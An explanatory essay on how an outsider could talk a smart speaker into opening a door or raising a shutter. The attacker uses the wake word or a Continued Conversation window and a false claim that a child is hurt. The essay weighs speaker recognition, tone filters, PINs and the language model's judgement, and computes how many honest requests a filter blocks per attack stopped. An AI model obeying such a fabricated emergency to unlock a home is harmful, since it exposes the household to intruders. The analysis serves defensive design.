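Suppose a smart speaker near an open window can control the front door. A stranger outside says the wake word, shouts that a child is hurt and tells the speaker to open the door.

The wake word doesn't stop an attacker speaking from outside the home, because everyone knows it. If somebody inside has just asked Gemini a question with Continued Conversation on, the attacker may not need the wake word. Acoustic fingerprinting recognises broadcasts, so it can't identify a live voice in one home as an attack. Signal filters that look for ultrasound also miss the attack, because it uses ordinary speech.

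Speaker recognition could stop an attacker from opening a smart lock by voice if the household has set it up and the device uses it for the lock. A reply on the Google Nest Community forum says Google's system treats some requests as a "guest query", without access to secure devices. It adds that this depends on how the makers of the speaker and the lock have built in Google's technology. A forum reply is weak evidence of what a given product does. A good clone of the owner's voice might also pass the check.

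If a man falsely claims that a child is bleeding to get a voice assistant to open a door, a filter for harmful words lets the request through because people ask for doors to be opened every day. A filter that checks tone, such as Pro-Guard, might react to his panic, but it might also react to a neighbour carrying a child who really is bleeding.

The language model might comply with the attacker's request or refuse it. Under the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, it should treat his story sceptically and offer to call for help. But it may mistake his voice for the owner's, and if it refuses, he can try again with a better story. Requiring a spoken "yes" would not stop him, because he can say it himself.

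A PIN stops an attacker who tells a voice assistant to unlock a door. With Alexa's default settings, the request fails before the assistant asks for a PIN, because unlocking by voice is off. If the owner has turned it on, the attacker needs the four-digit PIN and can't talk the assistant out of requiring it. He gets in only if he guesses the PIN or has overheard it. A duress code matters only if he reaches the owner and forces them to speak.

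The PIN also blocks an honest neighbour who is trying to help in an emergency, so the assistant should still alert the owner and call an ambulance. The neighbour should phone for help too. Google warns people not to rely on Gemini for requests that could lead to injury if they fail.

An intruder would have a better chance with a device for which Google does not require a PIN, such as an electric window shutter. He could activate the speaker by talking through the letterbox, then tell it to raise the shutter because he has to see whether the child is breathing. Unless the shutter's maker has added a PIN, the only remaining safeguards are speaker recognition, which the household may not have set up, and the language model's assessment of the request.

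### Honest requests blocked for each attack stopped

A household could try to close such gaps by running a filter on every request. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 2% of honest requests, the rate Qian and Li measured for Pro-Guard, and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The second figure is an assumption, since nobody has published a reliable one for homes.

Out of 10,000 requests, 9,999 are honest, and the filter blocks 2% of them, or about 200. Even if it catches every attack, it blocks 200 honest requests for each attack it stops. More generally, with *q* for the malicious share of requests, *f* for the false refusal rate and *t* for the share of attacks that the filter stops,

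honest requests blocked per attack stopped = (1 − *q*)*f* / (*qt*)

If the filter stops only 80% of attacks, the figure rises to 250. Catching more attacks can't bring it below 200, because *t* is at most 1. Getting below 200 requires either a lower false refusal rate or a larger share of malicious requests among those the filter checks.

Whether 200 refusals are too many depends on what the attack would have done. If each refusal irritates the family for a few seconds, 200 may be worth accepting to prevent a burglary, but not to prevent a prank with the lights. A family that makes 2,000 requests a year would face those 200 refusals over five years to stop one attack.

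The family can avoid most of those refusals by checking only risky requests. Suppose one request in 100 would open something, spend money or send private information, and the attacker always wants one of these. Out of the same 10,000 requests, the filter would then check 100, of which 99 are legitimate, and wrongly block about two in five years instead of 200, with the same protection against the attack. If the device asks for a PIN instead of blocking a suspicious request, an owner who remembers the PIN loses only the time it takes to say four digits.
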